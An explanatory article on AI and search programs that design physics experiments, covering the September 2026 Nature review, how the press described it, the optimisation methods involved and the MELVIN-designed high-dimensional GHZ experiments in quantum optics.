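# AI systems that design physics experiments: the Nature review of September 2026 and the cases behind it

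## What the Nature review of September 2026 says

On 2 September 2026 *Nature* published "Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence", a review article about computer programs that propose how to build an experiment. Physicists have traditionally relied on experience and intuition to choose an experiment's layout, meaning which components to use (lasers, mirrors, magnets, sensors), where to put them and how to connect them. They have then used computers to check the design or analyse the data. With the programs in the review, a researcher supplies a set of components and a goal, and the program searches for a layout that serves the goal well. Sometimes it finds one that no physicist had considered.

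Adrien (2026), in *L’IA conçoit désormais des expériences de physique inattendues*, an article on the French site Techno-Science, wrote that the review covers existing work in several branches of physics and finds that some AI tools now explore the form of an experiment itself. Older methods, by this account, only adjusted a few settings that people had picked in advance. None of the press coverage describes a new experiment in the review, and reviews do not normally contain one.

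The coverage names four of the authors. Mario Krenn is Professor of Machine Learning in Science at the University of Tübingen. His group, the Artificial Scientist Lab, moved there from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light in June 2025. Jonathan Klimesch also works at Tübingen, and Lukas Heinrich is at the Technical University of Munich. Philipp Haslinger works on quantum technologies and electron microscopy at TU Wien's Institute of Atomic and Subatomic Physics. Krenn came to the idea as a student in Vienna, when he left a program running overnight to search for a quantum experiment that his research group had been unable to find. In slides for a 2025 talk, he listed gravitational-wave detection, super-resolution microscopy and quantum-enhanced telescopes as areas for AI design. At least one author is therefore assessing a method he helped to develop. This is common because specialists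 write most reviews, but it is a reason to take the performance figures from the original papers and to closely examine the human design used as the baseline in each comparison.

### How strong the claim is

The claim that drew attention is that programs can beat people at this work. The reports word it differently, and the differences matter.

The University of Vienna made the strongest official claim in its news release of 3 September 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*, which says that in various areas of physics, AI can propose experiments that enable "more precise results" than human designs. Adrien said more cautiously that in several of the works under review, the layouts match or exceed the performance of specialists' designs. KopalniaWiedzy.pl's Polish report, *Sztuczna inteligencja pomoże projektować eksperymenty naukowe?* (Will AI help to design scientific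 experiments?), refers simply to better results.

Adrien's wording is the one to keep because it limits the claim to several works and allows for ties. It also doesn't attribute every success to precision, which doesn't fit even the opening story of the Vienna release. In that story, Krenn's group, in a student project, had no working layout for the effect it wanted. The program's proposal was valuable because it worked at all, and there was no human design to compare its precision with.

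A few good examples are enough to make "can propose" in the Vienna sentence true. But in the release, the university also says that a team "has shown" AI to be useful in designing experiments, and it answers "a clear yes" to whether AI can develop new ideas for them. A reader could easily take this for a new result. The university explains only afterwards that the team has presented the current state of the approach.

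HotHardware's *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined* goes further in that direction. The technology site calls the review a "study" in which researchers "demonstrate" that AI systems find set-ups superior to human ones "in precision and capability". It also describes how researchers at Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, use AI to adjust the controls of instruments in real time, for example in Mu2e, a search for the extremely rare transformation of a muon (a heavier relative of the electron) into an electron. HotHardware writes "concurrently", which tells a careful reader that this is separate work, but a hurried reader will probably miss it. No other report connects Mu2e with the review. As HotHardware describes it, the Fermilab software does parameter tuning, which means finding good settings for equipment whose layout people have already fixed,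 rather than designing the equipment.

The news reports on the review are probably not independent of one another. KopalniaWiedzy.pl names the news site Phys.org as its source, and its account of Krenn's student experiment follows the Vienna release almost step by step, so the two very likely go back to one text. The most recent reporting independent of the review is Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up with Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, from July 2025. Its summary also says that AI software was improving on the work of human physicists, but adds that the humans were still "doing a lot of baby-sitting". Quanta Magazine also wrote that AI had not yet led to new discoveries in physics. That may no longer be true at the end of 2026, but it separates new discoveries from better instruments, which the coverage tends to conflate. The claims in the 2026 coverage are about better instruments,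 which make discoveries more likely.

### Which fields, and how much exists

The reports also list different fields and make different claims about them. Adrien names fields where researchers have already applied the approach: quantum optics (experiments with single particles of light), particle detectors, neutrino antennas and gravitational-wave detectors. KopalniaWiedzy.pl lists particle detectors, gravitational-wave detectors and fusion reactors as areas where AI could play a significant part. The press reports therefore support describing fusion only as a possible use. Only the published papers on fusion devices can show whether it is more than that.

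Electron microscopy, Haslinger's own subject, is also among the prospects. KopalniaWiedzy.pl reports that the authors expect most from areas beyond human intuition, where people have little experience to draw on, and that Haslinger gives the use of quantum entanglement in electron microscopes as an example. Entanglement is a link between particles that makes measurements on one informative about the other. *Seeing with entangled quantum pairs*, a scilog article about his research, describes the scheme. An electron in the microscope creates a photon, and the two are, in theory, entangled. The electron flies on towards the sample while the photon goes into a camera. Because of the link, the photon can indicate whether the electron hit the sample, and if the camera can also record where each photon lands, the researchers can build up an image of the object. When scilog wrote about it, several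 groups were still trying to prove that the entanglement was there. Few people have a feel for which arrangement of such a microscope would work best, so a researcher might well want help from a search program. But this is Haslinger's expectation about his own field, and the coverage reports no finished design.

Adrien writes that researchers have built some of the proposed experiments in the laboratory. None of the reports gives a number or identifies them. Since the programs generally search using simulations, and only some designs have been built, much of the "match or exceed" claim must rest on calculated performance. Calculated performance is much weaker evidence for a large detector, which nobody can build on a bench to check, than for a small optical experiment.

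### The four ingredients

In any field, someone has to supply a list of components, a simulator, an objective function and a set of constraints before a search can begin. KopalniaWiedzy.pl mentions the components, the goal and the physical models, and Adrien adds the constraints. The Polish report also says the algorithm receives a large database of possible experiments. No other report includes this, and Krenn's student program apparently needed only a mathematical description of the parts. The phrase may be a loose rendering of "the space of possible experiments", or the claim may be true of only some methods.

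A very small laboratory will do as an example. It contains one laser, two identical mirrors and a light detector.

For each component on the list, the program needs a mathematical description of what it does to light. The laser emits light of wavelength λ, say 1,064 nanometres. Each mirror reflects a fraction R of the light and lets the rest through. The detector gives a reading proportional to the light that reaches it. Even a laser, two mirrors and a detector allow quite different experiments. A physicist can angle both mirrors to steer the beam round two corners into the detector, or place them facing each other, in line between laser and detector, so that light bounces back and forth between them in what physicists call a cavity. On a table with 100 possible places, these four parts can be arranged in about 47 million ways, not counting the choice of angles. Adding four more parts, all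 different, raises the count to nearly four million billion.

The simulator is a program that calculates what a proposed experiment would measure before anyone builds it. For the beam that turns two corners there is hardly anything to calculate: a fraction R² of the light arrives. For the cavity, the simulator has to add up the light waves from every round trip between the mirrors. If the mirrors absorb nothing, the sum comes to

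T = 1 / (1 + F sin²(2πL/λ)), with F = 4R/(1 − R)²

where T is the fraction of the light that reaches the detector and L is the distance between the mirrors. When L is a whole number of half wavelengths, the sine is zero and all the light gets through, odd as that sounds for two mirrors that each reflect nearly everything. A little away from that distance, almost none does.

An objective function, chosen by people, gives each candidate design a numerical score. If the physicist wants to detect tiny movements of one mirror, a sensible score is the steepness of T, meaning how much the detector reading changes per nanometre of movement. The two-corner layout scores about zero, because the beam still reaches the detector when a mirror shifts slightly. The cavity scores well, and its best score is proportional to the square root of F, so improving the mirrors from R = 0.90 to R = 0.99 makes it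 about ten times as sensitive. A different objective function changes the ranking. If the physicist only wants as much light as possible on the detector, no design beats pointing the laser straight at it without any mirrors.

The constraints limit the search to designs that people can build. Without them, a program would keep pushing R towards 1, because a higher R always gives a higher score. Real mirrors absorb and scatter some light, so the physicist might cap R at 0.99, keep L shorter than the table, and hold the laser power below the level that damages the mirror coatings. Stability is harder to deal with. At R = 0.90, the cavity transmits at least half the light over a range of mirror distances about 18 nanometres wide. At R = 0.99, the range shrinks to less than 2 nanometres, and the physicist has to hold the mirrors still to within a fraction of that. Vibration from a passing lorry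 would ruin this higher-scoring design. Adrien says more generally that a layout that looks excellent on paper is of little interest if nobody can make it or if it is too sensitive to real imperfections. A researcher can set a hard rule that rejects such designs or subtract a penalty from their score.

People supply all four ingredients and then analyze the designs that the AI proposes. According to KopalniaWiedzy.pl, a quick analysis sometimes shows that a proposal is interesting, but in other cases physicists confirm that a design would work and still struggle to explain why in simple terms.

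### The ambition of a universal simulator

Of the four ingredients, the simulator sets the limit on what a program can find, because a search cannot deliberately use an effect that the simulator leaves out. The cavity formula above covers one laser and two mirrors. It cannot model an electron beam, the spray of particles that a fast proton makes in a block of metal, or the hot gas in a fusion device. A design program therefore needs a new simulator when it moves from one field to another.

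KopalniaWiedzy.pl reports that Krenn and his team eventually want to develop something like a universal physics simulator. Researchers could leave the choice of components to it, much as they already leave tedious calculations to computers, and still set the questions and goals and interpret the results themselves. A single tool might be worth building for projects like Haslinger's microscope, since a program designing it would have to handle electrons and entangled photons together.

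A universal simulator would be difficult to build. A search may call its simulator thousands or millions of times, so the simulator has to be fast, but the more physics it includes, the slower it is likely to be. Shortcuts make it faster but less accurate, and a program searching for the highest score will sometimes find it in a design that the simulator gets wrong because of a shortcut. The coverage gives no date for the universal simulator and no account of how the team would build it.

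## Searching over layouts instead of tuning settings

Once a researcher has a component list, a simulator, an objective function and constraints, the whole design task fits on one line:

minimise L(s, θ) over s in S and θ in Θ(s), subject to gᵢ(s, θ) ≤ 0 for every i

Here s is a layout, and S is the set of all layouts that the component list allows. θ (theta) is the list of settings, which are numbers such as reflectivities, distances and laser powers. Θ(s) is the range those numbers may take, which depends on s because a layout with three mirrors has more settings than a layout with two. The loss, L, is the objective function with its sign reversed, so a lower number means a better design. Each gᵢ is a constraint, met when its value is zero or less. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, allow at most 10 milliwatts of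 light on the detector, so one of their g's is the power at the detector minus 10 milliwatts. They enforce this limit by adding a penalty to L.

In these terms, parameter tuning minimises L(s₀, θ) over θ alone, for one fixed layout s₀. Structure search minimises over s and θ together, which is harder because s doesn't change smoothly. If a mirror's reflectivity goes from 0.90 to 0.91, the loss usually shifts a little, and a program can work out which direction lowers it. But there is no layout halfway between one with two mirrors and one with three. A fair comparison of two layouts also requires tuning both first, since an excellent layout with bad settings can easily score worse than a mediocre one with good settings.

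### Where the line runs

The definition is not clear-cut, because a program can change the layout by changing only a setting. In the formula for the two-mirror cavity, if the reflectivity R is zero, then F is zero and T is 1 at every distance, so the light passes as if the mirrors were not there.

Whether varying R is best described as parameter tuning or structure search depends on the range allowed. If R may vary between 0.90 and 0.99, every candidate design has a cavity, so this is parameter tuning. If R may fall to zero, the candidates include designs with and without a cavity, so this is structure search, even if the mathematics looks smooth.

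Position is also hard to classify. The positions of the parts belong to the layout, but nobody would call moving a mirror by ten nanometres a new layout. *AI-assisted design of experiments at the frontiers of computation* (Vischia, 2025) describes TomOpt, a program that chooses the placement and size of detector panels around a ladle of molten steel so that passing muons reveal how full the ladle is. TomOpt changes the layout, but it is closer to tuning than a program that can swap one type of panel for another.

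*Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger, 2020) describes a small structure search from Peng Xue's group. The program tunes the eight settings of one optical block. If the result isn't good enough, it adds a second block and tunes all sixteen settings, and so on. The layout s is therefore just the number of blocks. The program took 30 minutes on a notebook computer to find a three-block experiment for cloning quantum states. The group built it, and the clones matched the intended states with an average fidelity above 98%.

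A program that can change the layout won't necessarily do so. *ADAPT for Science* (Feng, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared two programs that adjusted the same gravitational-wave detector for the same amount of time. Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, mostly kept the starting structure and reached a loss of 0.666. The team's own program, ADAPT, turned three optical branches down to almost nothing and reached a lower loss of 0.155.

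This matters for any claim that a new layout beats a human one, because some of the gain may come from better settings. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, therefore tuned their baseline, the planned LIGO Voyager detector, separately for each frequency range. Between 10 and 30 hertz, their best design was up to 9.5 times as sensitive as the original Voyager but only up to 2.2 times as sensitive as the tuned one, so much of the improvement was available without changing the layout. Even the 2.2 figure could somewhat overstate the new layout's advantage, because the tuning may not have found Voyager's best settings.

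### How many layouts there are

Suppose an experiment has ten positions and each can hold any of eight types of component. That makes 8^10 layouts, about 1.07 billion. A simulator that takes one millisecond per layout could test every layout in about 12 days. With twenty positions, the same simulator would need about 37 million years.

Those times are based on one simulator run per layout. If tuning each layout takes 1,000 runs, the 12 days become 34 years. A thousand computers would bring that back to 12 days, but would only cut the 37 million years to 37,000.

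The example is close to real cases. Feng and colleagues' detectors have nine interior cells, each with one of two types of beam splitter (a partly reflecting mirror that divides a beam) in one of four orientations. This gives 8^9, or about 134 million, combinations, not counting the choices for the twelve parts around the edge.

Components on an optical table don't sit in numbered slots, however, so Krenn and colleagues count differently. They take one laser, two detectors and N other elements, of which n are beam splitters and m = N − n are mirrors. The number of layouts is the sum, over all n from 0 to N, of

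2ⁿ × (2n − 1)!! × C(3n + m, m) × C(2n + 1, 2)

Each beam splitter can face two ways, which gives a factor of 2ⁿ. Each one also adds two paths where the next could go, so the number of ways to place them is 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 1), written (2n − 1)!!. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The first C counts the ways to spread the mirrors over the stretches of beam, and the second counts the ways to put two detectors at the 2n + 1 ends. The paper prints two of these factors slightly differently, but this version reproduces its totals. Three elements give 3,420 layouts and five give 2,598,330. With eight, the count passes a billion even without the choice of detector positions.

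The formula leaves out layouts in which light runs in a ring, and it counts many layouts that perform identically to others or do nothing useful. Even after correcting for both, trying every layout would be impractical.

### Random assembly with a growing toolbox

The simplest alternative is to try layouts at random and remember the ones that work. Krenn, Malik and colleagues (2015), in *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments*, did this with MELVIN, a program for quantum optics. Its loop, with a later refinement in the fourth line, is:

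```
toolbox = basic components
repeat:
    assemble a random layout from the toolbox
    if it fails a quick test, start again
    simulate it
    if the result meets the criteria:
        strip out parts that make no difference
        report the layout
        add it to the toolbox as a single item
```

The last line makes success much more likely. If only one sequence of ten parts works and there are eight types of part to choose from, a random guess has a one in 1.07 billion chance of being right. If the toolbox already holds five of those parts as one ready-made block, the program has to make only six correct choices, each from nine options. The chance rises to one in 531,441, which is about 2,000 times better.

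MELVIN's real gain was smaller but still large. The team used it to search for optical set-ups that move light through a fixed cycle of states. Without the growing toolbox, 250 hours of searching produced three set-ups for cycles of four states, four for cycles of six, and none for cycles of three or eight. With the toolbox, the program found set-ups for each of these cycle lengths in an average of 3.5 hours or less, although the search space held roughly 10^22 configurations.

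A program can also save time by checking the plan for a layout and ruling out some layouts without simulating them. For example, a layout that never brings together light from the two photon sources can't entangle all the photons in the required way. A broad target also helps. For one quantum state, Krenn and colleagues calculated that accepting every version that is equivalent up to simple adjustments gives over 2 million times as many targets.

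The weakness is the yes-or-no criterion, which scores a layout one part away from success the same as an empty table. Each additional part also multiplies the number of layouts to try. The toolbox helps only when solutions to simpler problems are useful in harder ones. However, the designs tend to be easy to read, because they consist of whole components without dozens of finely adjusted numbers.

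### Evolutionary algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm uses near misses. It needs an objective function that gives partial credit, and it runs like this:

```
create N random designs
repeat for G generations:
    simulate and score all N
    keep the best
    refill the population with altered copies
        and combinations of the survivors
```

A search with N designs per generation and G generations needs about N × G simulator runs. With a thousand designs, a thousand generations and a millisecond per run, that takes about 17 minutes. Real simulators are often much slower. AdaQuantum, a program from the University of Nottingham that designs light sources for precise measurement, ran for 96 hours on 16 processor cores. Its predecessor, Tachikoma, had already found designs that in theory more than doubled the precision of the best-known practical alternative. The Nottingham researchers also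 trained a neural network to sort candidates roughly by the type of light they produce, so that the program could put off the slow scoring until the search was moving toward promising designs.

When the search fails, it is usually because the designs in the population have become too alike. One early success leaves so many descendants that nearly every design is eventually a variant of it. If every small change makes that design worse, the search has reached a local optimum, a design that is better than any similar one but perhaps poor overall. Larger mutations or a rule that protects unusual designs can help, but both use simulator time on candidates that are mostly bad.

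### One large layout that contains many smaller ones

The vanishing mirror suggests a different approach. A researcher can build one oversized layout, full of parts that can fade out, and let the program adjust all of them at once. The structure search then becomes a smooth problem, and gradient descent can take over:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

∇L lists the slope for each setting, which is how fast the loss changes as that setting increases. The step size η (eta) sets how far the program moves. Quantum opticians search over layouts using graphs, and Krenn and colleagues did so using a grid of mirrors and beam splitters that has up to 187 settings in its three-by-three version. If the unneeded parts let all light through, the remaining parts can form Voyager or a layout no one has drawn before.

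Plain gradient descent only goes downhill from where it starts, so their program, Urania, surrounds it with a wider search:

```
fill a pool with thousands of designs, many of them random
repeat in 1,000 parallel runs:
    pick a design, with probability proportional to exp(−L/τ)
    add a little noise to its settings
    follow the slopes until L stops falling
    if the result is better, replace the original
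meanwhile:
    pick designs, remove parts that have no effect,
    and add the simpler versions to the pool
```

The number τ (tau) controls how strongly Urania favours good designs. Urania still picks weaker ones sometimes, which, together with the noise, helps the search escape local optima.

The cavity shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the program can adjust the two mirrors separately, the goal is again to detect small movements, and both mirrors start out fully transparent. Making only one mirror slightly reflective achieves nothing, since light needs two mirrors to bounce between. Both slopes are therefore zero, and the program leaves both mirrors transparent, even though similar settings would give a good detector. Random starting values avoid this trap but not others. Urania's loss often hardly moved for long stretches before dropping suddenly, so a researcher who sees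 a flat curve can't tell whether the search has finished or is about to find something.

Finesse, the standard simulator in this field, doesn't supply slopes. A program has to estimate them by changing one setting at a time and running the simulator again. With 187 settings, each step takes about 188 runs. Urania used about 1.5 million processor-hours in total, or about 170 years on a single core. A differentiable simulator would calculate all the slopes with roughly the computation of a few runs.

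Oversized layouts also produce designs with more parts than they need. Rana Adhikari, one of the physicists behind Urania, told Quanta Magazine of the early designs: "It was just a mess." To simplify them, the team set each optical element in turn to its highest or lowest transmission and kept it there if the sensitivity hardly changed. They also removed unneeded distances, replaced small groups of mirrors with single mirrors, and then tuned what was left. For one of the three designs they simplified by hand, they gave up half the sensitivity to get a simpler set-up. The performance reported for a full design may therefore not apply to a version that someone could build.

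### Surrogate models

When the simulator is the bottleneck, a neural network can stand in for it during most of the search. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues call their version SPROUT:

```
simulate 1 million random designs
train a network on the results
repeat:
    run gradient descent on the network to propose designs
    check the proposals with the real simulator
    add the checked results to the training data and retrain
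```

The network is differentiable and runs on graphics processors, so the team could run 200,000 searches at once. For a three-by-three grid, the slow simulator alone took 32 hours and 15 minutes to reach a set sensitivity. SPROUT took 3 hours and 24 minutes and cut simulator runs from 25.6 million to 2.2 million. The advantage was much smaller for a one-cell grid, where SPROUT took 54 minutes and the simulator alone took 70. The time comparisons slightly favor SPROUT because it had additional hardware, but the drop in simulator runs doesn't depend on that.

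A search can exploit the network's errors, just as it can exploit a simulator's shortcuts. The risk is high here because changing one mirror can alter a detector's sensitivity by up to ten orders of magnitude, and under 5% of the random training designs met the hardware limits. Checking the proposals and retraining the network on its mistakes reduces this risk. SPROUT's network sped up the smooth part of the problem, but the grid size, the orientation of the beam splitters and the position of the detector were discrete choices that people made in advance.

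Particle physicists also use surrogates, and Vischia notes that they need one wherever they can't write the chain from particle to measurement as a differentiable formula.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning works on discrete choices directly. A program places one component at a time, as a player makes moves in a game, and receives a reward if the finished experiment does what it should. Melnikov, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues (2017), in *Active learning machine learns to create new quantum experiments*, gave theirs 30 possible moves and at most eight components, which allows about 656 billion full-length sequences:

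```
start with an empty table
repeat:
    choose the next component a with probability p(a | table)
    simulate the table
until the target appears or the table holds 8 components
if the target appeared, raise p for the choices that led to it
```

Over time, the program becomes more likely to choose moves that have worked on similar tables. Given the same number of components to place, it found significantly more useful experiments than random assembly, with or without the growing toolbox.

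The difficulty is getting the first reward. In one test, the program trained on a simpler type of three-photon entanglement for 50,000 simulated experiments and then switched to a harder one, which it learned quickly about half the time. Without the earlier training, it made no significant progress on the harder target. Someone therefore has to know which easier problem leads to the harder one, and in a new field people may not know that.

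Several of these methods work well together. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) presents IfoScout, which combines reinforcement learning with gradient methods because choices of material and configuration have no gradient to follow. In the formula's terms, reinforcement learning can choose s by trial and error while gradient descent adjusts θ.

### Whether this is AI

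Urania searches for designs by following gradients, adding noise and deleting parts. Its paper calls this approach artificial intelligence, although the core algorithm, BFGS, dates from 1970 and no part of the program trains on data.

The terms used for this work have changed over the years. In 2015, Krenn and colleagues called MELVIN a "computer algorithm" and listed evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning as techniques from AI research that might improve it later. The 2020 survey used the term "computer-inspired". The textbook *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) introduces MELVIN as an AI-guided approach and then describes it as "heavily based on random search".

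There is a reasonable case for calling this kind of search AI. Search has been part of AI since the first chess programs, and few people say a chess computer isn't AI unless it learns. Vischia adds a more technical argument, that designing an experiment and training a neural network are the same kind of calculation. Researchers train a network by working backwards through a computation to find how changing each number would affect the result. The same technique works on anything a programmer can express as adjustable numbers, including the position of a detector panel.

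One argument against calling these programs AI is that not all of them clearly meet the definition Melnikov and colleagues use, in which an AI system interacts with an environment and learns from previous experience. Their own program fits, and MELVIN fits loosely because it stores what worked, but Urania hardly does, beyond reusing old designs as starting points. Mechanical engineers have used computers to design shapes since at least the late 1980s, and they call it topology optimisation. The AI label can also mislead readers about where the knowledge comes from. All the physics in Urania is in the simulator and the grid, both of which people wrote.

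"AI" is a fair name for the job, since choosing a layout used to take an expert, but it describes the method poorly. The method determines how a system can improve. A pure optimiser gets better with a faster simulator or a better starting layout but carries nothing over from one problem to the next, while a learning system can reuse what it learned from earlier problems. ADAPT draws its starting points from 15,409 earlier detector designs and has language models rewrite its search procedure, although the resulting procedure was still mostly the standard Adam optimiser. On eight detector layouts that were new to it, ADAPT reached an average loss of 0.204, against 0.452 for the best conventional optimiser in the same computing time.

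## Quantum optics: experiments found by MELVIN and its successors

Krenn's group began with quantum optics, where many experiments fit on a table or a chip. Physicists have built several of the programs' designs and measured how well they work.

### A state the Vienna team could not make

In late 2013, four physicists in Vienna, Krenn among them, were trying to entangle three photons in a way that nobody had managed. Their target was a version of the GHZ state, named after Daniel Greenberger, Michael Horne and Anton Zeilinger, who described it in 1989. In the simplest version each photon has two possible states, 0 and 1, and the three photons together are in the combination

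|000⟩ + |111⟩

Each term has an amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the probability of that result. Here the amplitudes are equal, so measuring one photon gives 0 or 1 at random, but all three photons always give the same result. Physicists use GHZ states to test quantum mechanics against local realism, the view that objects have definite properties before anyone measures them and that no influence travels faster than light.

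The Vienna team wanted to add a third level, giving the state |000⟩ + |111⟩ + |222⟩. Physicists call the number of levels the dimension, so this is a three-dimensional GHZ state. The team encoded the levels in each photon's orbital angular momentum, a corkscrew twist in the light wave that comes in whole-number steps.

According to Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*, the team spent weeks designing layouts at blackboards, but their calculations showed that none worked. Erhard, Malik and colleagues (2017) explain in *Experimental GHZ Entanglement beyond Qubits* that experience helped little because there was a general recipe for adding particles to a two-level GHZ state but none for adding levels. The team tried to exploit the state's symmetries and analogies with two-level experiments, but neither approach worked.

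Krenn then wrote MELVIN, the program that assembles layouts at random from a growing toolbox. It found a working layout within a few hours. Krenn and colleagues ran the full search, which covered a space of roughly 10^15 possible configurations, for about 150 hours on a notebook computer. In that search, MELVIN found experiments for 51 differently entangled states.

### How the layout works

The light comes from two crystals. Each crystal occasionally turns one photon of laser light into two entangled photons. If one photon in a pair has a twist of −1, the other has +1, and if one has 0, so does the other. The crystals produce pairs at random times, so the physicists count only the moments when four detectors click together (a fourfold coincidence).

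Each pair can have three combinations of twists, so two pairs can have nine. The layout has to get rid of six of these, which it does in three steps:

- A sorter sends odd and even twists along different routes. If one pair is odd and the other even, two photons end up in the same path and one detector stays silent. This removes four combinations.
- Of the two unwanted combinations that remain, one never puts a photon in all four detectors because of the way the rest of the layout routes it.
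- In the other, two identical photons meet at a beam splitter. Quantum interference makes them leave together, so again one detector gets nothing.

Three combinations survive. The photon in the first path is in the same state in all three, so it serves only as a trigger that tells the physicists when to look at the others. Those three photons are in the state

(|2,0,0⟩ + |3,1,1⟩ + |−1,−1,−1⟩)/√3

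which is the desired GHZ state once the levels have new labels.

Erhard and colleagues built the experiment in Vienna and recorded 1,652 fourfold coincidences in 378 hours, about one every 14 minutes, across 219 different measurements. Interference at the beam splitter suppressed the last unwanted combination by 83.4%; perfect equipment would have removed it. After subtracting accidental coincidences, the team found a fidelity (overlap with the ideal state) of 75.2%, with an uncertainty of 2.9 percentage points. If even one of the photons were entangled in only two dimensions, the fidelity could not exceed 66.7%. The result is about three standard deviations above that limit, which is good evidence that all three photons were entangled in three dimensions.

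The team proposed a test of local realism but did not perform it in this experiment. They estimated that their state would score 6.26 ± 0.25, only about one standard deviation above the local-realist limit of 6. A perfect state would score 9.

In *Experimental high-dimensional Greenberger-Horne-Zeilinger entanglement with superconducting transmon qutrits* (2021), an adapted version of MELVIN solved the same problem for a quantum chip. It worked with the chip's operations instead of optical parts and found a circuit for the three-dimensional GHZ state that fit the chip's wiring.

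MELVIN's component list had no filters for dimming a beam, so some of its 51 designs used beam splitters to discard half the light. In 50 of the 51 designs, one path ran from its crystal to its detector without mixing with any other. Krenn and colleagues worked out that this was useful because four photons can also appear when one crystal emits two pairs and the other emits none, and the unmixed path prevents those events from producing a fourfold coincidence.

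### The solution that looked like a bug

In early 2016, Krenn found a MELVIN solution with entanglement in ten dimensions, which he thought had to be a programming error. MELVIN had two crystals to work with, each producing photon pairs entangled in three dimensions, so he expected at most nine.

Krenn had assumed that each crystal contributes one pair of photons when he arrived at his limit of nine. The strange design used the double firings that the other designs filtered out. Its four photons could come from one pair in each crystal, two pairs in the first or two pairs in the second, and all three possibilities contributed to the same quantum state.

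*Entanglement by Path Identity* (Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team got from there to a general principle in stages. They first let the program use several crystals with overlapping output paths and took away beam splitters and every other way of making photons interact, and it still found solutions. They then restricted it to two-level polarisation (the direction in which the light wave vibrates), and the resulting design was simple enough for them to see the idea.

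The idea is that photons can become entangled because nobody can know, even in principle, which crystal they came from. Suppose that the photons from one crystal pass through a second and leave along exactly the same paths as the photons created there. Quantum mechanics then adds the amplitudes of the two possibilities, and not their probabilities. If each crystal alone would produce 1,000 pairs per second, the rate from both is

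2,000 × (1 + cos φ) pairs per second

where φ is a phase that the physicist can adjust by slightly changing the length of a path. The rate can be anything from 4,000 down to zero. At zero, the two crystals together produce no pairs, although either would produce 1,000 by itself.

Xin Yu Zou, Li Jun Wang and Leonard Mandel had demonstrated a version of this effect in 1991, and Zeilinger and his colleagues another in 1994, but using it to create entanglement was new. *Scientific American* quotes the physicist Aephraim Steinberg, who thought that people might never have come up with MELVIN's generalisation, and Eric Cavalcanti, who thought such programs were still far from having truly new ideas. Both can be right, because MELVIN found a combination that worked, and people recognised the old effect in it and turned it into a method. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection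 of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, embellishes the story a little when it mentions proposed experiments that were at first "dismissed as impossible", since the sceptic about the ten-dimensional state was the program's own author.

The method's crystals need only produce ordinary, unentangled photon pairs, which are easier to make than pairs with complicated twists. The method also tolerates some misalignment. If a tenth of the photons from the first layer of a four-photon experiment miss the overlap in each path, the events from that layer become about a third rarer, but the two possibilities can still interfere. The physicist can restore the balance by turning down the laser for the later crystals. The path lengths must match more closely, with any mismatch much smaller than the length over which the light waves stay in step. Krenn and colleagues expected the method, a generalisation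 made by humans, to produce three-dimensional GHZ states much more efficiently than MELVIN's original layout.

### Experiments as graphs

While they were simplifying these designs, Krenn and his colleagues noticed that the drawings looked like graphs, the mathematician's term for points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). Krenn, Firsching and colleagues (2026), in *A Tensor-Algebraic No-Go Theorem for High-Dimensional Photonic Greenberger-Horne-Zeilinger States*, set out the translation:

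- Each vertex is a photon path that ends in a detector.
- Each edge is a possible photon pair, with one photon in each of the two paths it joins.
- The colour of an edge is the level, or mode, of the photons. An edge can have a different colour at each end.
- The weight of an edge is a complex number that gives the amplitude for producing that pair.

Every detector fires exactly once when the pairs that appear cover each path once. In the graph, this is a set of edges that touches every vertex exactly once, which mathematicians call a perfect matching. The amplitude of a result c, such as |0000⟩, is

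ω(c) = Σ over M of Π over e in M of w(e)

The physicist multiplies the edge weights w(e) in each perfect matching M that gives the colours c, then adds up the products.

Take four paths, a, b, c and d. There are six possible edges and exactly three perfect matchings, and no two of these share an edge. Each matching can therefore have its own colour:

```
a–b and c–d in mode 0   gives   |0000⟩
a–c and b–d in mode 1   gives   |1111⟩
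a–d and b–c in mode 2   gives   |2222⟩
```

If all the weights are equal, the four photons are in the state (|0000⟩ + |1111⟩ + |2222⟩)/√3, a three-dimensional GHZ state. Six crystals can produce two pairs in 21 ways, counting those in which one crystal fires twice. Three of these put one photon in each path and give the three terms of the state. In the other 18, some path receives two photons and another none, so the physicists discard the event. For example, if the a–b and a–c crystals fire, path a gets two photons and path d stays empty.

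To build this, a physicist could arrange the six crystals in three layers of two. Each crystal produces photons with no twist, and a hologram in each path between layers adds one unit of twist. Photons from the first layer pass two holograms and arrive in mode 2, those from the middle layer arrive in mode 1, and those from the last layer stay in mode 0. Other groups have since produced three-dimensional GHZ states with four photons in the laboratory.

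### What happens with more photons

In 2016, Krenn and colleagues expected the pattern to continue. Six paths can be joined by 15 edges, which divide into five perfect matchings, so five colours should have given a five-dimensional GHZ state of six photons.

The design fails because six paths have 15 perfect matchings, of which only five have a single colour and the other ten mix colours. Even with only three of the five colours, one mixed matching remains. If a–b is an edge in mode 0, d–f in mode 1 and c–e in mode 2, those three crystals can also fill every path, which adds the unwanted term |002121⟩. With two colours there are no mixed matchings, and the design works. The mathematician Ilya Bogdanov proved in 2017 that, when all the weights are positive, four photons can reach three dimensions and any larger even number can reach only two.

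Weights can also be negative or complex, so extra crystals might cancel the unwanted term. *Connectivity Bounds for GHZ Graphs* (Chandran and Gajjala, 2026) includes a six-path graph in which two matchings both give |011000⟩ with opposite signs, so the term disappears. But that graph has only two dimensions. For a third, a program would have to find 135 complex weights that satisfy 729 equations at once. Krenn and Xuemei Gu conjectured that a third dimension was impossible for six or any larger even number of photons, and there were cash rewards for settling the question.

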